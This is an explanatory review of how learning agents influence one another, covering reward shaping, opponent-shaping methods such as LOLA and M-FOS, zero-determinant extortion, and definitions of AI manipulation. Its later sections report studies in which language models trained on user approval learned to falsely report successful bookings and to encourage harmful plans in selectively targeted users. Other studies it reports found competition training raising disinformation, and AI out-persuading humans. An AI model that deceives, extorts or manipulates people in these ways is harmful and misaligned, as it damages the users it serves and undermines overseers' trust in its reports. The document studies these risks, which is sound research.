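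| B's habits, smoothing of 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| A's reputation, smoothing of 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.71 |

The separate forecast causes a large drift, whereas smoothing alone causes only a small one. With the impacts used earlier, 0.8 for an acceptance and −0.2 for a refusal, a pending offer has a perceived impact of 0.025 at A's present estimate. A expects that after B answers, another pending offer will have a perceived impact of about 0.26, ten times as much. A counts this increase as a gain when planning, although it comes entirely from what A expects to believe.

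Experience corrects some of the error. If B actually refuses, A's estimate falls to 0.11. But the score adds up estimated impacts and never replaces them with the actual ones, so errors can last where A can't detect them. If B sometimes gives short weight and this leaves no trace in the state, A can't learn how often B does it. The simplest fix would be to let reputation change A's estimate of B's habits and derive the forecast from that estimate, so that B's answer has the same probability throughout the plan.

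Agents that estimate their influence with a learned model run a similar risk. Jaques and colleagues train this model separately, to predict what peers actually do, so an agent can't directly adjust it in its own favour. The agent could still come to prefer situations in which the model overestimates its influence.

### Which bonuses leave a game's solutions unchanged?

Designers often add a bonus to make learning faster, but some bonuses encourage behaviour the designers didn't intend. If A receives a bonus of 0.9 each time B's opinion of it changes from bad to good, A can collect the bonus repeatedly by offending B and then regaining its good opinion.

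Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for the change when it moves from s to s′:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let the potential be 1 when B thinks well of A and 0 when it doesn't, with a discount factor of 0.9. A gains 0.9 when it wins B over and loses 1 when it offends B. After discounting, the two cancel out. Keeping B's good opinion costs A 0.1 per step, which over an endless future adds up to exactly the initial gain. In general, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the first remains:

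$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The total bonus depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy remains the best. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other added bonus can make a worse policy look best in some environment. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), this remains true even if the designer knows certain kinds of facts about how the environment works.

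*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends the result to games. It considers Nash equilibria, sets of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, the bonus shifts the value of all of A's policies by the same amount, so A's best reply doesn't change. The same holds for every other agent, so the equilibria don't change either.

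In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) also proved the converse, that any bonus without this form changes the equilibrium of at least one game. In their example, an agent can go straight to the final state or make a detour. The direct route is better by Δ/2, but the bonus favours the detour by Δ, so the agent prefers the detour by Δ/2.

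The influence bonus does not generally have the required potential-based form. A potential-based bonus adds up to the same total from a given start, whatever A does. With B responding as before and a discount factor of 0.9, an even split between X and Y earns a total influence bonus of 3.68, while always doing X earns 0. The bonus is also never negative on the original measure, so A never loses any of what it has earned.

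Suppose X also brings A an ordinary reward of 1.0 and Y one of 0.9. Without the bonus, A always chooses X. With a weight of 0.5 on the bonus, A does best by choosing X only 58% of the time, so A doesn't always choose X in any equilibrium where B responds this way. Always choosing X remains A's best policy only if the weight is below about 0.057. Lu and colleagues' result doesn't imply that the bonus changes the equilibria of every game. If nobody reacts to A, for example, the bonus is always zero and the equilibria stay the same.

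### When the designer wants to change the game

It is sometimes desirable to change the equilibria. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and a potential-based bonus can't change that. A designer who wants cooperation has to change the payoffs or the rules, for example by letting the agents play again. The influence bonus changes the payoffs, and so does LR2 when it scales them by reputation.

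A potential-based bonus can still help when a game has several equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko prove that it works like giving a learning agent different initial estimates of how good each situation is. The agent then explores differently, which changes what all the agents experience and can lead them to a different equilibrium of the same game. A well-chosen potential makes them more likely to reach a good equilibrium but doesn't guarantee it.

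This suggests a cautious way to use influence, though this is again an inference that these papers don't test. The potential could measure how much influence A could have in each state. Early in training, the bonus would steer A towards states where others react to it, but it would add no overall reward for influencing them. A would then use its influence only when the ordinary reward made this worthwhile.

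### A verdict on each objective

Only some belief-dependent objectives can be treated as ordinary rewards. If C forms its opinions by a fixed rule, a designer can include C's opinion in the state and reward it like anything else. But C may interpret an act according to how often agents like A perform it. Mending a fence then has no fixed value, because it earns less esteem the more often bad buyers do it.

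A welfare objective is usually an ordinary reward with different terms. As long as B and C keep to their policies, their prospects in each state are fixed numbers that a designer can add to A's reward. Adding them can change the equilibria, since a buyer that gives enough weight to B's and C's losses no longer spreads the rumour. The difference reward is a partial exception, because it subtracts from the group's score only a term that A cannot affect, and so has the same equilibria as a game in which everyone receives that score.

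| Objective | Is influence an end in itself? | Can a fixed reward express it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived impact (RepNet) | No | Yes, if the state includes A's estimates | An ordinary reward that A calculates from its own estimates, which may flatter it |
| Payoff scaled by reputation (LR2) | No | Yes, if the state includes reputations | An ordinary reward in a different game |
| Influence reward | Yes | Not in general, because it depends on A's own habits | A different kind of objective |
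| Belief-dependent objective | Yes, where A seeks to change a belief | Only if others interpret A's acts by a fixed rule | Ordinary with fixed listeners, different with listeners who adapt to A's policy |
| Welfare objective | No, A influences others only to help them | Yes, while the others keep to their policies | An ordinary reward that counts other agents' gains and losses |

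## What happens when several agents seek influence over one another?

Two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each can keep to the right or to the left. They pass safely if both pick the same side. If both always keep right, they coordinate perfectly, yet the mutual information between their choices is zero because neither choice ever varies. This example is a useful check on the reasoning of Jaques and colleagues, who expect agents that maximise mutual information to become better coordinated. The table adds three other pairs of habits.

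| Drivers' habits | Safe meetings | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Both always keep right | 100% | 0 |
| A picks a side at random, and B picks the same side | 100% | 0.693 |
| A picks a side at random, and B picks the other side | 0% | 0.693 |
| Each picks a side at random, ignoring the other | 50% | 0 |

An agent has as much influence over a driver who always responds wrongly to its actions as over one who always responds correctly. Influence is therefore different from coordination, and rewarding influence can even give an agent an incentive to abandon a convention that works.

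Suppose B keeps right whenever A does. If A moves to the left, B follows nine times in ten, and otherwise they crash, which reduces A's reward by 10. Without an influence bonus, A always keeps right. With a bonus weighted at 0.5, A does best by driving on the left in about 8% of meetings, so about 0.8% of meetings end in a crash. Any positive weight makes A drive on the left sometimes, because the bonus for each drive on the left grows without limit as A does it less often. At a weight of 0.1, though, A would do it only about once in 86,000 meetings.

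If B always kept right whatever A did, A could not influence B and would have no reason to switch sides. So the bonus threatens a convention only when other agents would adapt to a change. In Cleanup and Harvest, where the same bonus raised the total reward, the agents started without a working convention for it to disrupt.

### Influencing what another agent learns

The influence bonus rewards an agent for changing what a peer does. In opponent shaping, an agent tries to change what a peer learns to do, usually to earn more ordinary reward for itself later. The "opponent" can be any other learner, including a potential partner.

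Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first well-known method, LOLA. Let θ_A and θ_B be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V_A and V_B their expected returns. A naive learner treats the other agent as fixed and takes a small step, of size δ, in the direction that most improves its own return:

$$\theta_A \leftarrow \theta_A + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_A} V_A(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

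A LOLA agent assumes that B is about to take a naive step of its own, of size η, and considers what its return will be after that step. It maximises

$$V_A(\theta_A,\ \theta_B + \Delta\theta_B), \qquad \Delta\theta_B = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_B} V_B(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

For small steps, this adds one term to the naive rule:

$$\theta_A \leftarrow \theta_A + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_A} V_A + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_B} V_A\big)^{\!T}\,\nabla_{\theta_A}\nabla_{\theta_B} V_B$$

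The factor ∇_{θ_B} V_A measures how much A would gain from a change in B's policy. The last factor measures how A's policy affects the direction in which B learns. Their product moves A towards policies that lead B to learn behaviour that benefits A.

In an invented example, B does A a favour with probability y, and A repays it with probability x. A favour costs the giver 0.3 and is worth 0.5 to the receiver, so

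$$V_A = y\,(0.5 - 0.3x), \qquad V_B = y\,(0.5x - 0.3)$$

Repaying only lowers A's payoff, so a naive A learns to stop. But B learns to do more favours only if x is above 0.6, and a LOLA agent takes this into account. When x and y are both 0.5, the naive term is −0.15 and the shaping term is 0.175η, leaving out the common factor δ, so a LOLA A learns to repay more often if η is above 0.86.

With η at 1 and x at 0.5, A increases its repayments only while B does favours less than 58% of the time. Above that, A loses more by repaying than it gains from B's further learning, so it cuts back. The same rule can therefore lead A to encourage B to do favours and then take advantage of it.

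### LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma

In Foerster and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Two naive learners earned −1.99 each, so they almost always defected. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, so both did better than two naive learners. Two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each.

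The LOLA pairs mostly learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other's last move. This gives each agent strong influence over the other and a good reason to cooperate, but mistakes lower their payoffs. If A defects once by accident, B defects in the next round while A cooperates, and they keep swapping roles. They earn an average of −1.5 per round until another accident or a more forgiving move ends the cycle.

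In these tests, each agent knew the other's exact policy. Foerster and colleagues also tried the coin game, where agents cooperate by leaving coins of their partner's colour for the partner to collect. When LOLA agents had access to each other's policies, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour. The figure fell to about 60% when they had to infer those policies from behaviour.

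Foerster and colleagues also tested whether a more sophisticated agent could exploit a LOLA agent by anticipating its attempts to shape its opponent. The more sophisticated agent earned −1.17 and the LOLA agent earned −1.14, both worse than when two ordinary LOLA agents played each other. The researchers found this encouraging, but left open whether an agent that searched more widely could succeed.

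### From reciprocity to extortion

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduces M-FOS, a method for training an agent, the shaper, to influence how its opponent learns. M-FOS treats each episode of the game as one move in a larger game. The shaper chooses a policy for the episode, and the opponent then learns from that episode. Because the shaper maximises its reward over 100 episodes, it can accept an early loss to teach the opponent behaviour that will earn the shaper more reward later. The shaper doesn't need to know the opponent's learning rule, although in the simplest games it does see the opponent's exact policy.

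The table gives the average reward per round in the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before.

| First agent and second agent | First | Second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 | −3.96 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 | −2.82 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 | −2.65 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 | −2.82 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 | −2.18 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 | −2.02 |

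Against a naive learner, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then alternated between a demanding policy and plain defection. The learner could have guaranteed itself −2 by always defecting, but ended with less because it adjusted too slowly to find the best response. Total reward was still higher than with two naive learners, since even one-sided cooperation produces more than mutual defection. However, replacing one of two LOLA agents with M-FOS lowered the total.

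The result against LOLA depends on how M-FOS is trained. Lu and colleagues trained it in two ways and reported the better result for each opponent. With a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most successful policies, M-FOS learned to exploit LOLA. With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, M-FOS earned −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, which is close to full cooperation.

M-FOS also learned a strategy close to zero-determinant extortion, which Press and Dyson had described in 2012. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls this a rediscovery, because M-FOS had no prior knowledge of the strategy. An extortioner chooses its probabilities of cooperating so that the two players' average rewards have a fixed linear relation. For example, suppose that A cooperates with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after only B defected, 0.5 after only A defected, and 0 after mutual defection. Whatever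 B does, the long-run averages then satisfy

$$v_A + 2 = 3\,(v_B + 2)$$

Compared with mutual defection, A always gains three times as much as B. B's best response is to cooperate every time, which gives B −1.57 and A −0.71. B is better off than under mutual defection but worse off than under fair cooperation. If A is also learning, B may do better by refusing to cooperate until A changes its policy, but naive learning doesn't account for that possibility.

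### When both agents try to shape the other

Two LOLA agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma but do very badly in Chicken, where each driver can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, they get 0. If only one swerves, it loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 100. In Lu and colleagues' tests, two naive learners earned about 0 each, while two LOLA agents earned −85.96 each, so they crashed in most rounds.

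In the game of chicken, going straight is a good way to teach a naive learner to swerve. Two LOLA agents each treat the other as a naive learner, so both go straight and wait for the other to swerve. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape its opponent without having to adapt to the opponent's own shaping.

Two M-FOS agents avoided this outcome and earned about −0.01 each. Lu and colleagues trained them first against naive learners only, then increasingly against each other, because they expected the result without such a schedule to be unstable and to depend heavily on the starting policies.

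An early commitment can also decide who gives way. When M-FOS began with a random policy in Chicken, LOLA was already going straight after its first update, and LOLA earned 0.87 while M-FOS earned −0.94. When M-FOS could choose its first policy, it earned 0.50 and LOLA earned −1.50, and their combined payoff fell from −0.07 to −1.00.

A Nash equilibrium assumes fixed policies, so it is a poor fit for agents that keep learning and try to direct each other's learning. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes an "active equilibrium", which consists of the agents' policies and the rules they use to update them. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the policies stay the same. The definition also covers repeating cycles, such as two drivers taking turns to cross a narrow bridge first.

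According to *Game-Theoretical Perspectives on Active Equilibria* (2022), agents that aim to influence the long-run outcome can earn more than agents that look only a limited number of updates ahead. In each game it examined, some active equilibria were more effective than any Nash equilibrium. But agents must search for good ways of learning as well as good policies, and they may not reach a better equilibrium even if one exists.

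### A concern for others that depends on how they behave

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplified opponent shaping so that an agent no longer needs to simulate its opponent's learning. An action's advantage is how much better it is for an agent than the agent's average prospects in that situation. An ordinary learner takes actions with a positive advantage more often. Under Advantage Alignment, agent A replaces its own advantage at step t with

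$$\text{Adv}_A(t) + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}\,\text{Adv}_A(k)\Big)\,\text{Adv}_B(t)$$

The sum in brackets measures how well A has done recently, with older steps counting for less, and β sets the strength of the shaping. Suppose βγ is 0.9 and an action harms A by 0.1 but benefits B by 0.4. If the sum is 0.5, the action scores −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08, so A learns to do it more often. If the sum is −0.5, the score is −0.28, and A learns to avoid it.

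The formula therefore works like a welfare objective whose weight on B's gains changes with A's experience. The weight is positive when the interaction has gone well for A and negative when it has gone badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat.

Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA implicitly makes a similar adjustment if the policies are represented in certain ways. They also prove that the extra term has no effect at a Nash equilibrium, so in the driving example Advantage Alignment would give A no reason to abandon the right-hand side, unlike the influence bonus.

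Advantage Alignment was also tested in larger groups, in a game similar to Harvest where five copies of a trained agent shared the apples with two greedy agents. On a scale where random play scores 0, the five copies averaged 1.63 when trained with Advantage Alignment, 0.94 when trained as ordinary selfish learners, and 0.39 when each was trained to treat the sum of everyone's rewards as its own. These scores come from the best of ten training runs. Agents that care about others unconditionally may leave more apples for the greedy ones, while agents that reciprocate can withhold cooperation.

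### What happens with language models

Those experiments used small neural networks trained from scratch. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether a language model could shape another model that was still learning. It used two copies of Gemma 2, each with about two billion parameters. The naive copy updated after every episode of 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after five episodes and saw a running count of past outcomes.

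The table compares the average rewards per round when two naive learners play each other with those when a shaper plays a naive learner. These versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt have no negative payoffs. The totals are sums of the reported averages.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent | Total without shaper | Total with shaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 4.06 |
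| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 | 2.60 | 7.92 |

The shaper earned more in every game, but the stag hunt was the only one in which both agents gained. In the prisoner's dilemma, the joint payoff doubled even though the opponent lost nearly everything it would otherwise have earned. Mutual cooperation would have produced a joint payoff of 6, so exploitation would look like partial success if judged by joint payoff alone.

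The opponent could have earned about 1 per round by defecting, so it had not learned its best response. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. Giving a naive learner extra information about past rounds did not produce the same exploitation, which suggests the shaper benefited from adapting across its opponent's updates.

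Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's goal. When they raised its reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, both models learned to cooperate almost always. When its reward was instead the sum of both players' payoffs, the equilibrium shifted to one where the shaper cooperates and the opponent defects. That outcome gives a total of 4, compared with 2 if both defect, so retaliating would lower the shaper's reward. Their experiments did not pair two shapers or let the models communicate.

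In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used Advantage Alignment to train agents that could talk, based on Qwen 2.5, a seven-billion-parameter model. In their game Trust-and-Split, two players divide coins after each receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 and the other at 1. The players exchange messages, then claim coins, and both hands become public afterwards. Their combined score is highest when they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more.

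Ordinary reinforcement learning made every model tested greedy, including models from other families. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins. The table gives average rewards for different pairings in Trust-and-Split and in a simpler game where players divide several kinds of item without talking. "Shaper" means an agent trained with Advantage Alignment.

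| First agent and second agent | Dividing items without talk | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Shaper and shaper | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Shaper and unconditional cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Shaper and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Unconditional cooperator and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

Two shapers earned about a third more than two greedy agents in the first game and about 50% more in the second. They also lost little to greedy opponents but took some advantage of unconditional cooperators. The averages cover eight training runs, two of which ended in greedy play. The method also failed on another model, Olmo 3, whose outputs became malformed in all three runs.

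Piche and colleagues then trained selfish learners against fixed opponents. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, the learner learned to take most of the reward, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. Against a fixed shaper, the learner could not do better by being greedy, and it learned to cooperate. The shaper was smaller than GPT-OSS-120B and had less general ability, but it had a better policy for playing against selfish learners.

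### When does the group benefit?

Influence helps most clearly when the same outcome is best for all agents but they must coordinate to reach it. In the stag hunt, both language models get their highest payoff if they hunt the stag together, but a model that hunts it alone gets nothing. The shaper could move its partner to the better equilibrium without making either worse off. In matching pennies, one player wins whatever the other loses, so influence cannot raise their total payoff, though it can make play more stable. Two LOLA agents settled into the equilibrium of choosing heads and tails equally often, while naive learners failed to converge.

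Most of the games fall between these extremes, and in these, repeated encounters matter a great deal. In a single prisoner's dilemma, a purely selfish player has no later round in which to benefit from another's learning. In Foerster and colleagues' repeated version, tit-for-tat can deter defection when the discount factor γ is at least 0.5. An agent that defects gains 1 now, but if it then defects forever, it loses 1 in every later round. The discounted loss is γ/(1 − γ), which is at least as large as the gain when γ ≥ 0.5. Foerster and colleagues used γ = 0.96, well above this threshold.

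Repeated meetings allow harmful influence as well as good, because they also give an extortioner time to train its victim. None of these experiments tested shaping between agents that meet only once and never hear of each other again. Reputation can sometimes replace repeated meetings, as gossip does in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

Exploitation is easier when one agent is better at modelling the other. Naive learners did worse against M-FOS and the language-model shaper than against each other. But LOLA raised a naive learner's reward in the prisoner's dilemma, so the better modeller does not always harm the other agent. When the agents share a goal, as in the stag hunt, the better modeller's advantage can benefit both.

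Equal ability doesn't guarantee a good result either. Two equally sophisticated LOLA agents crash in Chicken because each is wrong about the other in the same way. Giving both agents more power to influence each other may therefore do harm unless each also recognises that the other is trying to shape it. The coin game provides some evidence that an accurate model helps, since LOLA agents cooperated less when they had to estimate each other's policies than when they had full access to them. But this comparison covers only one method of estimation and doesn't show how accurate an agent's model has to be.

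Advantage Alignment does not need to predict an opponent's learning, but during training it uses information about how well every agent is doing. A developer that trains all the agents itself can supply this information. Rival traders in the grain market would have to disclose their earnings to one another or estimate them, and a trader could then gain by misreporting its own.

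## When does influence become manipulation, and can the objective prevent it?

An agent that shapes what a peer learns usually does so without telling the peer. Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions by four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if it chooses the influence, through something like planning, because the influence serves an objective. The influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and harmful if it leaves somebody worse off than they would otherwise have been.

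Carroll and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation. They report broad agreement that a deceiver intends to make somebody believe something the deceiver thinks is false, but a system can also manipulate people without giving them false beliefs. For example, a recommender can keep viewers watching a long series by exploiting their reluctance to waste the time they have already spent on it.

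### Four acts by one buyer

Suppose A buys grain from B on credit and competes with C for it. In an honest good deed, A mends B's fence, is open about wanting B's business, and means to pay its debts. In a good deed for show, A mends the fence to get credit that it plans not to repay. In a selective report, A tells B that C paid late twice last year but leaves out the thirty times C paid on time. In a lie, A tells B that C is bankrupt, knowing this is false.

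| Act | Incentive and intent | Covert? | Harmful? | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest good deed | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good deed for show | Yes | Yes, B doesn't know the plan | If the bad debt exceeds the value of the fence | Yes |
| Selective report | Yes | Yes, B doesn't know what is missing | Yes, to C and perhaps to B | Yes |
| Lie | Yes | Yes | Yes, to C and perhaps to B | Yes |

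All four acts involve incentive and intent, so they cannot separate honest from dishonest influence. They do exclude accidents. If A praised C's rival by mistake and this hurt C, A would have influenced B without intending to.

Checking whether A's statements are true doesn't distinguish the acts either. Everything A says in the selective report is true, but A wants B to conclude that C is unreliable, which A doesn't believe. In a similar example from Carroll and colleagues, someone tries to keep a traveller off a plane by mentioning real recent crashes.

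A good deed for show can be deceptive without being harmful. If the mended fence is worth 0.2 to B and the unpaid debt is 0.5, B loses 0.3 overall. If the debt is only 0.1, B gains 0.1 overall, though A has still deceived it. If A mends the fence purely to win business but intends to pay, B is right to trust A with credit. B may be wrong about A's motives, but that is deception only if A meant to mislead B about them.

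Covertness separates the honest deed from the other three, but it is not clear what has to be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective that is hidden from them. Under this definition, the selective report might not count as manipulation if B knows that A wants to keep C out of the market, even though B doesn't know about the thirty payments. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

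Threats don't require secrecy. If A says it will spread a rumour unless B sells cheaply, B knows exactly what A is doing. Carroll and colleagues call this coercion, because the target is aware of the influence and doesn't accept it. Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be equally open. A rule that prohibits only hidden influence would allow both.

### What each objective gives A a reason to do

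None of the objectives compared so far contains a term for manipulation. The table shows when each objective gives A a reason to perform the four acts.

| Objective | Honest good deed | Good deed for show | Selective report or lie about C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, or perceived impact | If better treatment repays the cost | If defaulting gains more than it loses in later treatment | If B then treats A better, allowing for the risk of discovery |
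| Influence reward | If it changes what B does | If it changes what B does | If it changes what B does |
| Reward for B's good opinion of A | Yes | Yes, until B finds out | Only if B judges A by comparison with C |
| Reward for B's true beliefs | If it shows B what A is like | No | Only if it leads B to a true conclusion |
| Welfare of B and C | If B gains more than A gives up | No, if B's loss outweighs A's gain | No, if the harm outweighs the benefit |

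An agent A that maximises ordinary reward or perceived impact has no fixed preference between being honest and only appearing honest. When many trades remain, A has reason to pay its debts honestly because doing so protects its reputation. Near the end of the market, the same objective may favour defaulting. A designer who sees A behave well for a long time therefore can't conclude that A's objective rules out deception.

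Suppose that B sells to C with probability 0.8 after a full and honest account of C's record, 0.4 after the selective report and 0.1 after the lie, and that A chooses each of these a third of the time. The honest account gives A an influence reward of 0.282, the lie 0.270 and the selective report only 0.002, because the selective report leaves B close to its average behaviour. As long as B keeps responding this way, A does best to alternate between the full truth and the lie.

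A welfare objective gives A a reason to avoid harmful deception, but not all deception. If B is about to make a bad deal, a lie that stops the deal would improve B's welfare. As the *Among Us* experiments showed, an objective that rewards true beliefs can instead reward invented evidence, as long as the conclusion is true.

### An incentive is not yet evidence

Carroll and colleagues describe a way to look for incentives in a diagram of causes and effects. An agent has an incentive to control something, such as B's opinion, if a path runs from the agent's action through that opinion to the agent's reward. The diagram shows which kinds of influence could increase the reward, but a real system may never learn to exert them because of a lack of data, too little training or a poor learning method. A system can also manipulate people without such an incentive, for example by imitating manipulative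 text in its training data.

One way to test for intent, which Carroll and colleagues discuss, is to change how a system's actions affect the world and see whether the system adapts. If A stops mending fences when B can no longer find out who mended them, A was probably mending them to improve B's opinion of A. But an honest buyer who hopes to win business might also stop. The test therefore detects an attempt to influence B, but we need further evidence to call it manipulation.

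Measuring beliefs has a similar limit. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites work in which agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations. Good advice also changes beliefs, so a change is not enough to show that the agent misused its influence.

### Models that learn from users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval leads to manipulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on this feedback and collected new conversations.

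The model learned a different bad behaviour in each setting. It learned to encourage users in a therapy-like chat when they wanted to do something harmful. It learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool failed, since the users couldn't see the error. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks of risky choices and to agree with extreme political views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

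Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", so that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everybody else appropriate advice. Targeting these users raises the model's average reward. Suppose a harmful reply earns 1 from a gameable user and −1 from anyone else, and a good reply earns the reverse. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.96, while giving harmful replies only to the gameable 2% earns 1. The average gain is tiny, but the targeting loses no reward in the other 98% of conversations, so they do not discourage it.

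Public benchmarks for flattery and toxicity often missed the problem. The trained models generally scored about the same on them as before training, and at 2% the differences disappeared. Developers who look only at a model's average behaviour could therefore overlook serious harm to a small group.

The models' written reasoning sometimes described deceiving users, usually for their own supposed good. This looks like evidence of intent, but Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply. The study shows most clearly that models can learn through training to find and exploit weaknesses in feedback. It doesn't measure how many real users have those weaknesses, because the researchers specified how the simulated users would respond. They consider one of their settings unrealistic. In that setting, users enjoy the harmful choice and then rate the model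 more highly.

### Models that compete for an audience

A year later, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) replaced approval with competition as the training signal. GPT-4o mini played 20 simulated readers, who chose between two versions of a message. The messages were sales pitches based on real product descriptions, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the versions that most readers preferred. The table reports a second version of the training, in which the models also learned to predict the readers' comments.

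Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for problems. The figures are percentages of messages before and after training.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Populist language in campaigns | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |
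| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The best-known result is a 188.6% rise in disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. Llama's rate in the same task fell by more than a quarter, so although the problem is real, it is less uniform than one might conclude from the Qwen result alone.

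The summary of the results also combines figures from different models, pairing Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. After training, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often, even though they beat the untrained model's pitches only about 50.5% of the time. Success with the audience therefore can't fully explain the increase in misrepresentation. Some of it may come from fine-tuning itself, and training a model on randomly chosen messages would help to test this.

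El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. This shows that what the model learned from simulated customers also worked on real ones, but it doesn't show that the false claims caused the preference.

The examples don't show whether the models intended to deceive. One sales pitch said that a watch case was made of silicone, though the description didn't mention silicone. One post reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article said at least 78. Both statements could mislead readers, but a model could make either mistake through carelessness. El and Zou's evidence supports the claim that competition can make false statements more common. By the usual definition, deception also requires that the model intended to make readers believe something it took to be false.

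### How persuasive are current systems?

An incentive to manipulate matters more if a system can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader.

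Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed people's ratings by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters. The debaters had chosen the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. After being coached against the AI, they were still 4.1 points behind. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

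The likely reason is that the unrestricted AI gave more information, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation compared with about 12 for the restricted one. The number of claims predicted persuasion closely, whether or not the claims were true. People also had very little sense of when a partner was making things up, with a correlation of just 0.05 between the share of claims that were false and how much they suspected it.

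In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6p. The AI's effects on opinion faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effects were no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

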